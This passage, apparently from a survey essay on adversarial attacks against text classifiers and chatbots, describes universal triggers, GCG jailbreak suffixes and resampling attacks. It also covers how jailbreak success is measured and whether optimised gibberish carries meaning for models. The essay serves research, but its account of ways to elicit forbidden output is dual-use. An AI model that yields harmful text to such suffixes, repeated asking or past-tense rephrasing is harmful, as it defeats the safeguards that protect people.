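The sceptic also has some support here, because AddAny's word sequences worked best on the system the search had made them for. Sequences made for one system cut its score from 80.0 to 2.7, but two systems of a different design fell only from 71.4 and 75.4 to 48.8 and 51.1. The grammatical sentences made for the same system brought those two down to 32.7 and 34.2. The gibberish evidently exploited something specific to its target as well as a weakness the other systems shared.

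The weakness was hard to fix even when the added sentences were readable. Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with AddSent-style sentences added, and its score under that attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the score dropped to 39.2. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

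Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, excluded words that express an opinion from their universal triggers for film reviews. Otherwise the search might have put "amazing" in front of a negative review, which would have blurred the correct label. The search found three unrelated words that cut a classifier's accuracy on favourable reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The reviews themselves were unchanged, so a reader who skipped those words would still find them favourable.

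The same team attacked programs that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Putting the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut accuracy from 89.5% to almost zero on pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first. The correct label is less certain in this case, since a reader might take "nobody" as a denial. But the trigger helped diagnose a flaw in the programs. In the training data, "nobody" had the strongest statistical link to sentences that contradict their partner, and the programs had learned this shortcut. Wallace and colleagues could then choose new triggers from the statistics alone. The word "tv", which denies nothing, cut one program's accuracy to 1.45% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first.

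Wallace and colleagues also found a nonsensical string that made GPT-2 write racist text. They judged that attack by what the model wrote, since open-ended text has no single correct label to preserve.

### What readable triggers gained and lost

Wallace and colleagues hoped that others would find grammatical triggers, which would be stealthier and easier to interpret. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for such triggers in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. They point out that a program could spot the earlier film-review trigger just by looking for rare words. The trigger's words appeared on average 14 times in a collection of reviews, compared with about 6,700 times for words in ordinary reviews.

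One attack used a program that turns a list of random numbers into an ordinary-looking phrase, instead of choosing words one by one. The search adjusted the numbers to make the phrase more harmful to the classifier, but kept them close to their starting values to keep the phrase natural. It repeated this from 256 starting points and chose a phrase by weighing harm to the classifier against fluency.

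The readable triggers were only somewhat weaker than the older ones. With eight-word triggers, accuracy on unfavourable reviews fell from 82.6% to 8.6%, compared with 2.9% for the older method. On favourable reviews it fell from 89.0% to 27.0%, compared with 15.5%. When Song and colleagues asked people whether texts were natural, they said yes to 83% of genuine texts, 44% of those with the new triggers and 23% of those with the old ones. More than half of the readable attacks therefore still seemed unnatural, but the results show that an attack on a classifier could work without being complete nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later paper with a similar title, again looks for sensible triggers because ungrammatical ones can be detected.

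A readable trigger can make it harder to preserve the correct label, however, because its meaning can change the right answer. A meaningless string avoids this problem. Song and colleagues attacked a program that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and one of their triggers described some women taking a photo the month before. If an attacker adds this to a sentence that did follow, the combined text makes a claim that the other sentence doesn't support. The program's accuracy on such pairs fell to zero, but some of its new answers may have been right. In the human study, participants judged whether the texts seemed natural, not whether the original labels were still correct.

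A classifier can also fail when there is no longer a correct label. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a procedure that removes the least important words from an input, one at a time, as long as the model's prediction stays the same. People were less accurate on the shortened inputs, but the models gave the same answers. The paper attributes this partly to overconfidence, and its remedy is to train models to be less certain about such fragments. This weakens the sceptic's comparison of a suffix with random letters, because high confidence about nonsense is a fault even when the classifier has to choose one of two labels and either choice is excusable.

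### Objections to the rules

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that researchers had adopted the rule that changes must be small or unnoticeable without asking whether attackers needed to follow it. They wrote mainly about image classifiers, but their question applies to text as well. They defined an adversarial example as any input an attacker designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles an ordinary input. They listed five kinds of restriction on an attacker and looked for a realistic case of each.

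| What the attacker has to submit | A case from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A copy that people cannot tell from a given original | None that they found compelling |
| A changed version of a given original, with its content intact | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | Someone in disguise passes guards and a face-recognition camera |
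| Anything that carries certain content | A spammer sends an advertisement past an email filter |
| Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will accept a worse picture. The spammer can write a message from scratch. In many cases an attacker would benefit from being less noticeable but could succeed without it. Gilmer and colleagues also questioned a popular example of the time, in which an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, because knocking the sign over would be easier.

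Gilmer and colleagues also explain that the early work on small changes to images had no security motive. Researchers adopted the rule, a strict limit on the size of a change, because it made attacks easy to score, and they hoped that solutions to this toy problem would carry over to others. In practice, the best defences against small changes did not seem to protect against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that small changes may be worth studying for scientific reasons, but they want researchers who claim to be working on security to justify the rules with at least one real system.

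Four years later, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, raised the same objection about text. Researchers use altered text to study security, evaluate models, explain their behaviour and produce more training data, and Chen and colleagues argue that most papers mix these purposes. For security, they recommend testing attacks on security tasks and starting from what real attackers want. They released a collection of suitable datasets, Advbench, and an attack based on simple rules of thumb, which they report has more practical value than earlier methods.

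Chen and colleagues question the demand that nobody should notice the change, but an attack must still preserve the label. A spam filter that lets a message through has made a mistake only if the message is still spam. Not all researchers stopped requiring changes to go unnoticed. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, published the following year, still calls imperceptibility "necessary", and Dyrmishi and colleagues defended a more limited version of the requirement for text that has to convince a human reader. That is reasonable for a phishing email, which fails if its reader grows suspicious, but a spammer may not mind if an advertisement looks odd, provided that people can still read the offer.

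## What counts as a successful attack on a general-purpose model

Unlike a spam filter, a chatbot doesn't sort messages into categories, so there is no correct label to compare its reply with. Researchers who attack chatbots have mostly stopped comparing the prompt with an original text and now look only at what the model writes.

### Two definitions

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give the usual definition for a classifier. Take an ordinary input x with the correct label y, and choose some measure D of how much two inputs differ. An altered input x′ is a valid adversarial example if

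D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

where f(x′) is the label the classifier gives and ε is a small number that limits the change. The limit is meant to preserve the correct label. The guide allows exceptions. Someone who disguises a piece of malware can rewrite as much of the code as they like, provided that the program still does its damage.

In their 2023 experiments on chatbots, Carlini and colleagues used a much shorter definition. If Gen(X) is the model's reply to a prompt X, and isToxic is a test for forbidden text, then X is a successful attack if

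isToxic(Gen(X)) = true

For models whose replies vary between attempts, the team suggests requiring this to happen with more than some chosen probability. The definition mentions no original input, so the prompt doesn't have to resemble one. The team made no effort to keep its attacks meaningful. It reported how much it had altered the images in its image attacks only to show how easy the attacks were, and it saw no inherent reason to keep the alterations small.

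### Why the limit on the input disappears

Rando and colleagues explain the change in the 2026 conference version of their critique. Step by step, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Whether a classifier's output is wrong depends on the input. "Dog" is a mistake for a photograph of a cat and correct for a photograph of a dog.
2. An attacker who could submit anything could replace the cat with a dog. The label would change, but the classifier would have made no mistake.
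3. Researchers therefore had to keep the attacker close to the original picture, which they did by limiting the change in the pixels.
4. The safety rule for a chatbot concerns only the output. The model should never produce harmful text, whatever the prompt.
5. No prompt makes a harmful output correct, so researchers have no equivalent of the cat-and-dog swap to exclude. The reason for keeping the attacker near an original input is gone.

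If this argument is right, an unreadable suffix is as valid as any other prompt. Rando and colleagues, however, see the missing limit as one reason research on language models is in trouble, and they do not offer the argument as a defence of such suffixes.

The fourth step is a simplification. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that what counts as harmful varies with context and personal values, and that developers train their models to follow different rules. Some benchmarks count copying copyrighted text as a failure, even for models whose developers never restricted it. For an attack to count as successful, the model has to break a rule that it was meant to follow.

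The rule also depends on the input in prompt injection. An assistant that sends an email has done nothing wrong if its user asked for it, but has failed if the instruction came from a stranger's web page, even though the output is the same. Rando and colleagues' argument therefore fits jailbreaks better than planted text, although an attacker who plants text is just as free to choose the words.

The last step removes only one reason to limit the attacker. Schwinn and colleagues give two others. A limit can reflect what a real attacker can do, for instance if the attack has to go unnoticed. It can also make a test informative, because an attacker with no restrictions can usually get past any defence. These reasons matter for judging practical threat and comparing attacks, but neither is a reason to deny that a model has failed when it writes forbidden text in response to nonsense.

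In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside the conditions a defence claims to cover may be important research but does not break the defence. By that standard, a company that promised only that its chatbot would refuse plainly worded requests could dismiss an attack that used an unreadable suffix. But the general rule that Rando and colleagues describe as typical is that a model should not produce outputs that can "harm others", and it has no exception for strange prompts.

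### What a capable model should do with nonsense

The sceptic compares a chatbot's response to an unreadable suffix with a classifier's label for random letters. The classifier has no right answer because it must call every text favourable or unfavourable, even when the text is neither. But a chatbot can respond correctly by refusing, or by saying that it doesn't understand and asking what the user meant. It can do this without working out what the string means, so the string's lack of meaning doesn't excuse a forbidden reply.

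A chatbot's reply can also do harm by itself, whereas a wrong label on a film review harms nobody until someone acts on it. Carlini and colleagues asked a model that accepts pictures to write a vile letter to a neighbour, and it produced a polite one. When they added a picture optimised for the purpose, it wrote a stream of abuse. Another attack of this kind got a model to advise on getting away with murder. The researchers thought the advice was rather poor, probably because the model was not very competent, and expected that a better model might give more usable advice. If so, the same attack would become more harmful as models improve, even if it did not succeed more often.

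The usual suffix attack would meet the most important part of the older standard, because the suffix, though suspicious-looking, leaves the right response unchanged. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) defines a jailbreak as a transformation of a request that the model should reject into another prompt with the same intent. "Write a rude poem about my neighbour" still asks for a rude poem when brackets and word fragments follow it, so a model that should refuse the original request should also refuse the version with the suffix. Jia and Liang relied on the same reasoning when they added gibberish to Wikipedia paragraphs.

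This doesn't help when the search writes the entire prompt, as in some experiments by Zou and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues. The prompt may contain no readable request from which to infer a right answer, so we can tell that the model failed only by applying the rule about outputs.

### Hard cases

If we judge an attack by the model's output, the prompt "please repeat" followed by harmful text counts as a success, although it reveals nothing new. Rando and colleagues conclude from such cases that there is no universal standard for which prompts count as valid or new.

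Whether the output of a successful attack must give the attacker something they did not already have depends on the kind of harm. That requirement seems right for dangerous instructions. It works less well for abuse, because someone who gets a shop's chatbot to insult another customer harms that customer without learning anything new.

The same condition helps in judging prompts that already contain the forbidden information in a form nobody can read. In Zou and colleagues' test with exact harmful strings, the prompt that GCG found might have contained parts of the target string or led the model to it in some other way. In both cases the researchers had supplied the text themselves when they set the target, so success showed that the search could control the model closely, but not that the model had revealed anything.

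An ordinary suffix attack is different because it optimises only for an agreeable opening that restates the request. The model supplies the rest of the response. This is especially clear for a universal suffix, since 20 tokens cannot hold the answers to 100 different requests.

Suppose instead that a search finds a string that makes a chatbot write "7 3 3 9 1". If nobody has told the model to avoid those numbers, the reply breaks no rule and the string is not a jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Comparison requires valid measurement* with an invented standard that counts an attack as successful if the reply contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone can apply that standard without error, but it has nothing to do with safety.

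Yet harmless targets are useful for measuring the strength of a search, which is why the GPT-2 tests in 2023 and the *Claudini* comparison used them. Schwinn and colleagues want more experiments like these, and propose training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know in advance that a working prompt exists. Extracting the key would harm nobody, but the attack would be valid because it made the model break a rule it was trained to follow. The word "Hacked" in the *Claudini* test of prompt injection was also harmless, but writing it was a failure because the user had asked for something else.

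### Compliance without useful content

The most common hard case is a reply that neither refuses nor helps. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of standards for judging success. The loosest counts any reply other than a refusal, even if everything in it is wrong. The paper adopts the strictest, which requires a reply to be relevant to the harmful request, factually correct, in the right order where order matters, and complete enough to use. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) similarly excludes replies that miss the attacker's aim altogether and replies that offer only fragments.

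Much of the early work used a loose test, searching replies for refusal phrases, because it was easy to run. Other researchers used programs that detect toxic language, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that a reply can be toxic without answering the request, and a dangerous answer can be polite.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice matters. They ran eight kinds of attack on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One evaluation looked for refusal phrases. Another used a language model as a judge, which gave a refusal zero and scored every other reply on how specific and convincing it was, with success set at more than half of the maximum. For GCG, and for the same requests with no attack, they report these success rates:

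| Prompt and evaluation | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, refusal phrases | 0% | 30% | 8% |
| GCG, refusal phrases | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| No attack, stricter judge | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| GCG, stricter judge | 18% | 34% | 28% |

On Vicuna, the suffix seems to add 60 percentage points to the success rate by the loose standard but only 10, or five requests out of 50, by the strict one. By the strict standard, it still adds 18 points on Llama 2 and 28 on Qwen3, so not all of GCG's successes are empty replies. These figures are rough because Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG for 250 rounds, half as many as Zou and colleagues, did not repeat the experiment, and had not checked their judge against human labels.

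Readable attacks can also be counted as successful when the model hasn't complied. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by the loose standard and 2.7% by the strict one. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies that the researchers examined merely translated the request back into English. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that unreadable suffixes are particularly likely to mislead judges, because the suffixes may confuse the model into writing replies that only look compliant.

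Neither the strictest nor the most lenient standard is right for every purpose. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* acknowledges that its strict standard may miss cases in which the model should have refused. If the rule is "do not help with bombs", a confident but useless recipe breaks it, so the attack is valid, but it is weaker evidence of a practical threat because nobody could build anything from the recipe. The distinction hardly arises for an abusive letter. One request in Nguyen and colleagues' set asks for a letter to somebody's employer with false accusations, which can do harm without any correct facts.

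Better judges would help, but a perfect one is probably unrealistic. Boreiko and colleagues observe that a judge able to recognise every jailbreak would solve the whole problem. A developer could run it on every reply and block the jailbreaks it detected.

### The costs of having no limit

Gilmer and colleagues held that a useful threat model must restrict the attacker enough that no practical attack always works, but leave enough freedom to do damage that no practical defence always holds. A definition that counts "please repeat" as a successful attack is hard to reconcile with this requirement.

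Research on image classifiers usually limits how much an attacker can change a picture, and removing that limit gives researchers a way to check their test. An attacker without a limit can always succeed by substituting a different picture, so if a defence still seems to work, something is wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check does not carry over to chatbots, because attackers already have no such limit and automated attacks still often fail. A low success rate is therefore as ambiguous as the early results on Vicuna were.

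Rando and colleagues note that researchers now also count attacks that change the model itself, by fine-tuning it or pruning it (removing some of its weights). Letting an attacker retrain an image classifier would have been pointless, because anyone can make a classifier inaccurate that way. With a language model, the attacker wants the information inside, and can damage the model's other abilities as long as the information comes out. It isn't obvious how to rank a suffix against an attack like that.

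Even attacks that only use prompts can differ in how many chances they get. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which GCG succeeded on 31% of requests and a rival method on 89%. The rival left the prompt alone and changed the settings that control how the model picks its tokens. It produced 392 replies to each request and succeeded if the best of them passed, whereas GCG got a single reply. If a reply has probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

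1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%, so the comparison could not show that the rival was the better attack.

They then sent Llama 2 the 160 requests from a large study of jailbreaks, with no attack added. They drew 50 replies to each request and set the model to choose its tokens unusually randomly. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had a reported success rate of 88% on Llama 2, and most of the others were below 60%, though the two teams used different judges.

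Some of this success was also easy to achieve because not all of the 160 requests were harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a company's policy would forbid. The original study had found that Llama 2 complied with 31% of the requests at the first attempt. Complying with a harmless request is not a failure, whatever the method of attack.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise with more clearly harmful requests and ordinary settings, asking Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times without changing a word. The search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, the stricter judge gave 50%, and one of the researchers, reading the replies informally, put it at about 42%. If the lower figures are right, asking again is a valid attack that needs no ingenuity. Unlike "please repeat", it also shows that a model that refuses a request once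 may comply the next time.

Several researchers have proposed restoring a limit on attacks. Boreiko and colleagues would restrict how improbable a prompt's wording may be and report how much computation each attack uses. They also say agreed limits have a drawback, since the rule allowing only small changes brought progress on images but held back work on attacks with other restrictions.

These complaints apply less to GCG than to most jailbreaks. A researcher comparing two searches or two models can keep the request, the length and position of the suffix, and the number of rounds constant. It is much harder to define a fair comparison between two people who each persuade a chatbot over several messages.

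Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, in a list of objections to their own proposals, that comparability has a drawback. People, rather than automated searches, discovered that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past most leading models of the time. Researchers might never have noticed this if they had studied only well-defined problems.

### Whether the field is worse off

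Rando and colleagues also consider four opposing views. One is that researchers are finally working on the real problem rather than a toy version. On this view, researchers could also define toy problems for chatbots, such as jailbreaks restricted to a fixed-length prefix, but have mostly chosen to study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating an attack on a loosely defined problem is worthwhile when the possible harm is clear and immediate. But they still prefer narrow, formal problems for scientific understanding, and they doubt that a field that can't solve those will solve the larger one.

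On another view, the premise of Rando and colleagues' argument about inputs suggests that chatbots may be easier to defend than image classifiers. A classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give cats that label, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Developers might find the internal signals that precede such outputs and block them every time. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Similar methods for detecting altered images looked promising until better attacks defeated them.

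The reply is fair, but it also shows a weakness in the rule that a model should never produce harmful output. If the outputs are harmless individually and dangerous only in combination, none of them breaks the rule. This problem doesn't arise when a suffix attack gets a model to answer a plainly harmful request, because a single output contains the harmful text.

Some researchers argue that developers need only enough layers of protection around a model to make failure rare, not a model that never fails. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers have protected users, but they worry that outsiders cannot properly test defences that are complicated and secret. They point to past cases in computer security where this led to serious breaches.

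The last view is that progress is already visible, since newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this is probably true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the worst ones and say that most models still produce harmful text under attack. Schwinn and colleagues recall that some commercial models became resistant to Zou and colleagues' GCG suffixes soon after the suffixes had worked on them, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies had made the models more robust or had only obstructed the attack.

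## Whether unreadable text carries meaning for the model

Knowing that a model has broken its rule in reply to nonsense does not tell us why the nonsense worked. A string that means nothing to a person might still encode something the model can use. It might instead disrupt the model's refusal without meaning anything, or exploit an accident in one set of weights. These explanations lead to different predictions:

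| If the string … | … we should find that |
|---|---|
| encodes content the model can use | its tokens have some relation to the output, swapping a token for a related word changes the output in a related way, and such strings also work for harmless purposes |
| disrupts refusal without meaning anything | the internal activity behind refusal falls, one string works with many requests, and it adds nothing where the model had no reason to refuse |
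| exploits an accident of one set of weights | its tokens have no visible relation to the output, small changes break it, and it fails on other models |

More than one explanation can be true of the same string. For example, a suffix that amounted to "answer in the style of a manual" would have content and also make refusal less likely. Much of the evidence comes from prompts that are entirely nonsense, so it may not apply to jailbreak suffixes, which usually follow a readable request.

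### Nonsense that produces a chosen sentence

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tested how precisely nonsense can control a model. They collected 800 target texts, 200 each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, company emails and a set of harmful strings. For each target, they ran GCG for 1,000 rounds to find a 20-token prompt that would make a chat model write it. The prompt contained no readable request. An attempt succeeded only if the reply contained the exact target.

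On the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, the search succeeded for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences, 40% of the headlines, 35% of the emails and 81% of the harmful strings. The figures for Llama 2 were 40%, 29%, 20% and 55% respectively. For random strings of tokens, the success rate was below 3%. So the prompts cannot make a model write any text at all, and seem to work by steering it towards text to which it already assigns a fairly high probability.

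Unreadable prompts also seem to rely on what the model has learned. Cherepanova and Zou searched for prompts that would make Llama 2 produce 60 facts from the Harry Potter books, and ran the same search on a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The search succeeded for 66% of the facts on the original model and 36% on the one trained to forget.

Disrupted refusal can't explain these results, because a model would not normally refuse to write a sentence about a footballer. Cherepanova and Zou found that the harmful strings were easier to elicit than any of the harmless texts, and they suggest that safety training does not extend to such unusual prompts. But the harmful strings were also more predictable to the models than the headlines and emails were, and predictable text was generally easier to elicit, so predictability may explain part of the difference.

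The prompts contained some clues to their targets. On average, about two of their 20 tokens also appeared in the target, although prompts that shared more tokens with their targets were not significantly more successful. Other tokens hinted at the target's source. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the sentences, and some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". A person might also guess from these clues what sort of text was coming. Yet the prompts' perplexity was as high as that of random tokens. On another measure, which captures how far each token narrows down the next, they were about a fifth of the way from random tokens to natural prompts.

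The unreadable prompts were also very fragile. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. Removing the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts for Llama 2, whereas an ordinary request would usually still work without a comma. Some of this fragility is due to strict scoring, which counted one wrong word in the reply as a failure. In one failed search, for example, Vicuna correctly described an album as the second and final one by a Russian group but named the wrong group, so the prompt had evidently conveyed most of the sentence.

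### Which tokens matter

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues analysed such prompts in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024). They recorded how a model continued passages from Wikipedia, then used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. Their main results come from 208 prompts for Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained only to continue text.

They first deleted tokens one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. The search has to fill all ten places even when fewer tokens would work, so some are probably padding. Nearly half of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, code fragments or similar, compared with about a quarter of those that remained.

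The last token of a prompt was almost always necessary. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occurred in a large sample of the model's training text, but the pair formed by a prompt's last token and the continuation's first token was about as common in that sample as pairs from ordinary prose.

The team next tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each remaining token. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Half of them had 15 or fewer, but the average was 303, because some tokens could be swapped for hundreds of unrelated ones. The tokens with few substitutes behaved more like words, so that "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran".

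Some substitutions changed the continuation in a way that made sense. With "Phoenix" in an otherwise garbled prompt, the model wrote about the largest city in Arizona, and with "Toronto" in the same place, it wrote about the largest city in Canada. We would expect this if the string encodes content, but the overall pattern is weak. Rakotonirina and colleagues examined the roughly 3% of cases in which a substitution changed exactly one word of the continuation. The substitute was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of these cases, while the token it replaced was closer to the new word in 48%.

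Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for nonsense that would reproduce a model's whole range of replies to an ordinary prompt. If p\* is the ordinary prompt and p is another prompt, they measure the distance between them as

d(p\*, p) = average of [log P(reply | p\*) − log P(reply | p)]

where the average runs over the replies the model gives to p\*. The distance is zero if both prompts make every reply equally likely. The team collected 100 replies from Vicuna to each of 100 ordinary prompts and used GCG to find a prompt that made those replies as likely as possible. They call the result an "evil twin". For comparison, they showed the replies to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt.

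One of the ordinary prompts asked for a description of how stars form. GPT-4's guess, a sensible question about what leads to the creation of new stars, had a distance of 16.3 from the original, while the garbled twin had a distance of 4.4. If the logarithms are natural, a typical reply to the original prompt was about 80 times less likely after the twin and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question.

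The search had adjusted the twin to fit those particular replies, and nobody had done that for GPT-4's question, so the result doesn't mean that Vicuna understands nonsense better than English. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) gives similar examples, in which a small model assigned a phrase a higher probability after optimised nonsense than after the real text that had preceded it. In both cases, the researchers compared the same quantity that the search had optimised.

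Many of the twins also began as readable text. Melamed and colleagues got much better results when they started the search from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt, and the twin about star formation still contained "of stars". Twins that started from GPT-4's guess were closer to the original prompt than the guess itself in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for twins that started from arbitrary tokens. A readable starting point therefore helps but isn't essential, since even the twins that started from arbitrary tokens roughly matched GPT-4's guess.

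Melamed and colleagues tested whether the model responds only to a few leftover keywords in such twins. They replaced individual tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word. This generally changed the replies more for the twins than for the ordinary prompts, so the odd-looking tokens also affected the replies.

The deletion tests on Pythia measured something different, which may explain why they seem to support the opposite conclusion. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only whether the model's most likely continuation stayed the same, which it can do even when the probabilities shift considerably. They also tried thousands of common tokens as replacements and found that some made no difference, whereas an unknown-word placeholder is a strange thing to put in a prompt. Both sets of results fit a prompt in which most tokens have some effect, a few have none, and many of the effective ones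 could be swapped for other tokens.

Natural prompts behaved similarly. When Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the deletion test on the original Wikipedia passages, they could remove an average of 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation, often leaving telegram-like text. The last token was again the most important. Shuffling the tokens nearly always changed the continuation for both kinds of prompt. The researchers conclude that optimised prompts exploit general features of how models process text.

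That may be less true of chatbots. Only one of the six models in the study was trained to follow instructions, and on that model the team could shorten 27% of the optimised prompts, compared with 60 to 86% on the others.

### Garbled passages and leftover words

If a garbled string has content, a model should be able to use it for a task that the search did not prepare it for. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested this by garbling a passage and then asking ordinary questions about it. They built the strings as follows:

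1. They took a readable passage, such as a statement that Carly had collected seven starfish with five arms each and one with 14.
2. They shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks at random.
3. They swapped tokens in much the same way as GCG, keeping the swaps that made two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, more likely to reproduce the original passage when told to translate the string into natural language.

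One set of passages, SynContextQA, described invented people and companies, so models could not answer from memory. The other, SimGSM8K, consisted of 100 fairly easy school maths problems. Duan and colleagues report that models given the garbled versions recovered 82.0% of their original accuracy on SynContextQA and 61.6% on SimGSM8K. Those figures match the averages for five models that the search had not used.

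The passages kept many of their original words, which could explain the result without any hidden language. Duan and colleagues also tested the shuffled text from step 2, before the search had changed it, and this gives some idea of how much the leftover words contribute:

| Average accuracy of the five models | SynContextQA | SimGSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words and exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
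| Garbled passage after the search | 80% | 54% |

On the questions about invented facts, shuffled words alone recovered more than half of the original accuracy. The scoring made this easier because it only checked whether the answer contained the right keyword. In one example, the passage says that GoldMine's share price increased by 20% in the past week. The garbled version has lost the word "increased" but still contains the company's name and the figure, so a model asked for the size of the increase could copy the number.

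Copying helps less with a maths problem, where the model has to work out how the numbers relate to each other. Shuffled words recovered less than a third of the original accuracy there, and the search then doubled the score. The search therefore helped, but perhaps partly by undoing the shuffling. It rewarded strings from which a model could recover the passage, and nothing stopped it from moving back towards the original wording. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably contain original words, and that excluding those words made the results significantly worse. Their figures therefore mostly show how well models cope with very noisy text that still contains many of the right words.

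The team's analysis of Llama 3's internal states supports this interpretation. They removed each token in turn and measured how much the model's final internal state changed. Removing tokens from the original passage generally changed it more than removing the noise around them. As the model processed the question, the internal state for the garbled passage also became more like the state for the original, especially at the words related to the passage. The question apparently helps the model put the useful words together, much as it would help a person reading a jumbled sentence.

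The team also fine-tuned models on 1,000 instructions garbled in the same way, paired with normal answers. These models performed about as well as models trained on readable instructions, winning 47 to 52% of direct comparisons, and did better overall than models trained with random tokens in place of the instructions. The garbled instructions must have contained usable information, though the models probably learned a good deal from the readable answers alone.

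### What models can read and people cannot

Text can have an exact meaning and still be unreadable to most people, like a weather report in Morse code. Whether a model can use such text depends on its training, so we can't tell just by looking at a string whether the model will treat it as noise.

The harmless shuffled and garbled passages give some evidence that this ability varies with model size. On SynContextQA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model correctly answered 29% of the questions about shuffled text, while the 70-billion-parameter model answered 73%. For garbled text, the figures were 63% and 93%. Both models correctly answered nearly every question about the original text, so the larger model's advantage came from handling the disorder better.

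The results on the maths problems are less clear. The larger Llama model solved 100% of the original problems and 75% of the garbled ones, while the smaller model solved 58% and 50%. The smaller model therefore lost a smaller share of its accuracy when the text was garbled.

Newer or stronger models did not always score higher. GPT-4o scored 61% on the shuffled SynContextQA passages, below the older GPT-3.5 at 73%, and Mistral-7B did much better than the smaller Llama 3. The ability seems to grow with size in at least one family of models, but these few results don't establish a general trend, and all of the models are more than two years old. The general safety risk is that a filter or human moderator may let through a message that they cannot read but the model can.

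### The same answer by a different route

A model could also produce the right output from an unreadable string while processing it differently from the sentence the string replaces. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) looked for such a difference in two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. They had the models complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to, using either human-written prompts or five-token prompts found by AutoPrompt, the 2020 search method. On the larger model, the machine-made prompts gave the right answer 46% of the time and the human-written ones 29%.

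The researchers then recorded which of the model's internal units each prompt activated and scored the overlap between pairs of prompts from 0 to 100. They compared human prompts, AutoPrompt prompts and prompts made of numerical vectors that do not correspond to real tokens. Overlaps were 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. When two human prompts activated similar units, they also tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60 on the larger model. For pairs of one human and one AutoPrompt prompt, the correlation was 0.13.

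These results are evidence against the idea that the model simply decodes optimised nonsense into an English sentence and then handles it as usual. Kervadec and colleagues tentatively suggest that only natural prompts use the parts of the network that deal specifically with language. Cherepanova and Zou found that their nonsense prompts produced internal states distinct from those produced by natural prompts and by random tokens.

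Duan and colleagues did find that garbled passages came to resemble the originals inside the model, but their search had optimised the strings for translation back into English, and many of the original words remained in them. The studies probably cover different kinds of nonsense. Model size may also matter, since human and machine-made prompts tended to overlap more in the larger of the two models Kervadec and colleagues tested, but two small models are too few to draw a conclusion from.

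### How attack strings get past refusal

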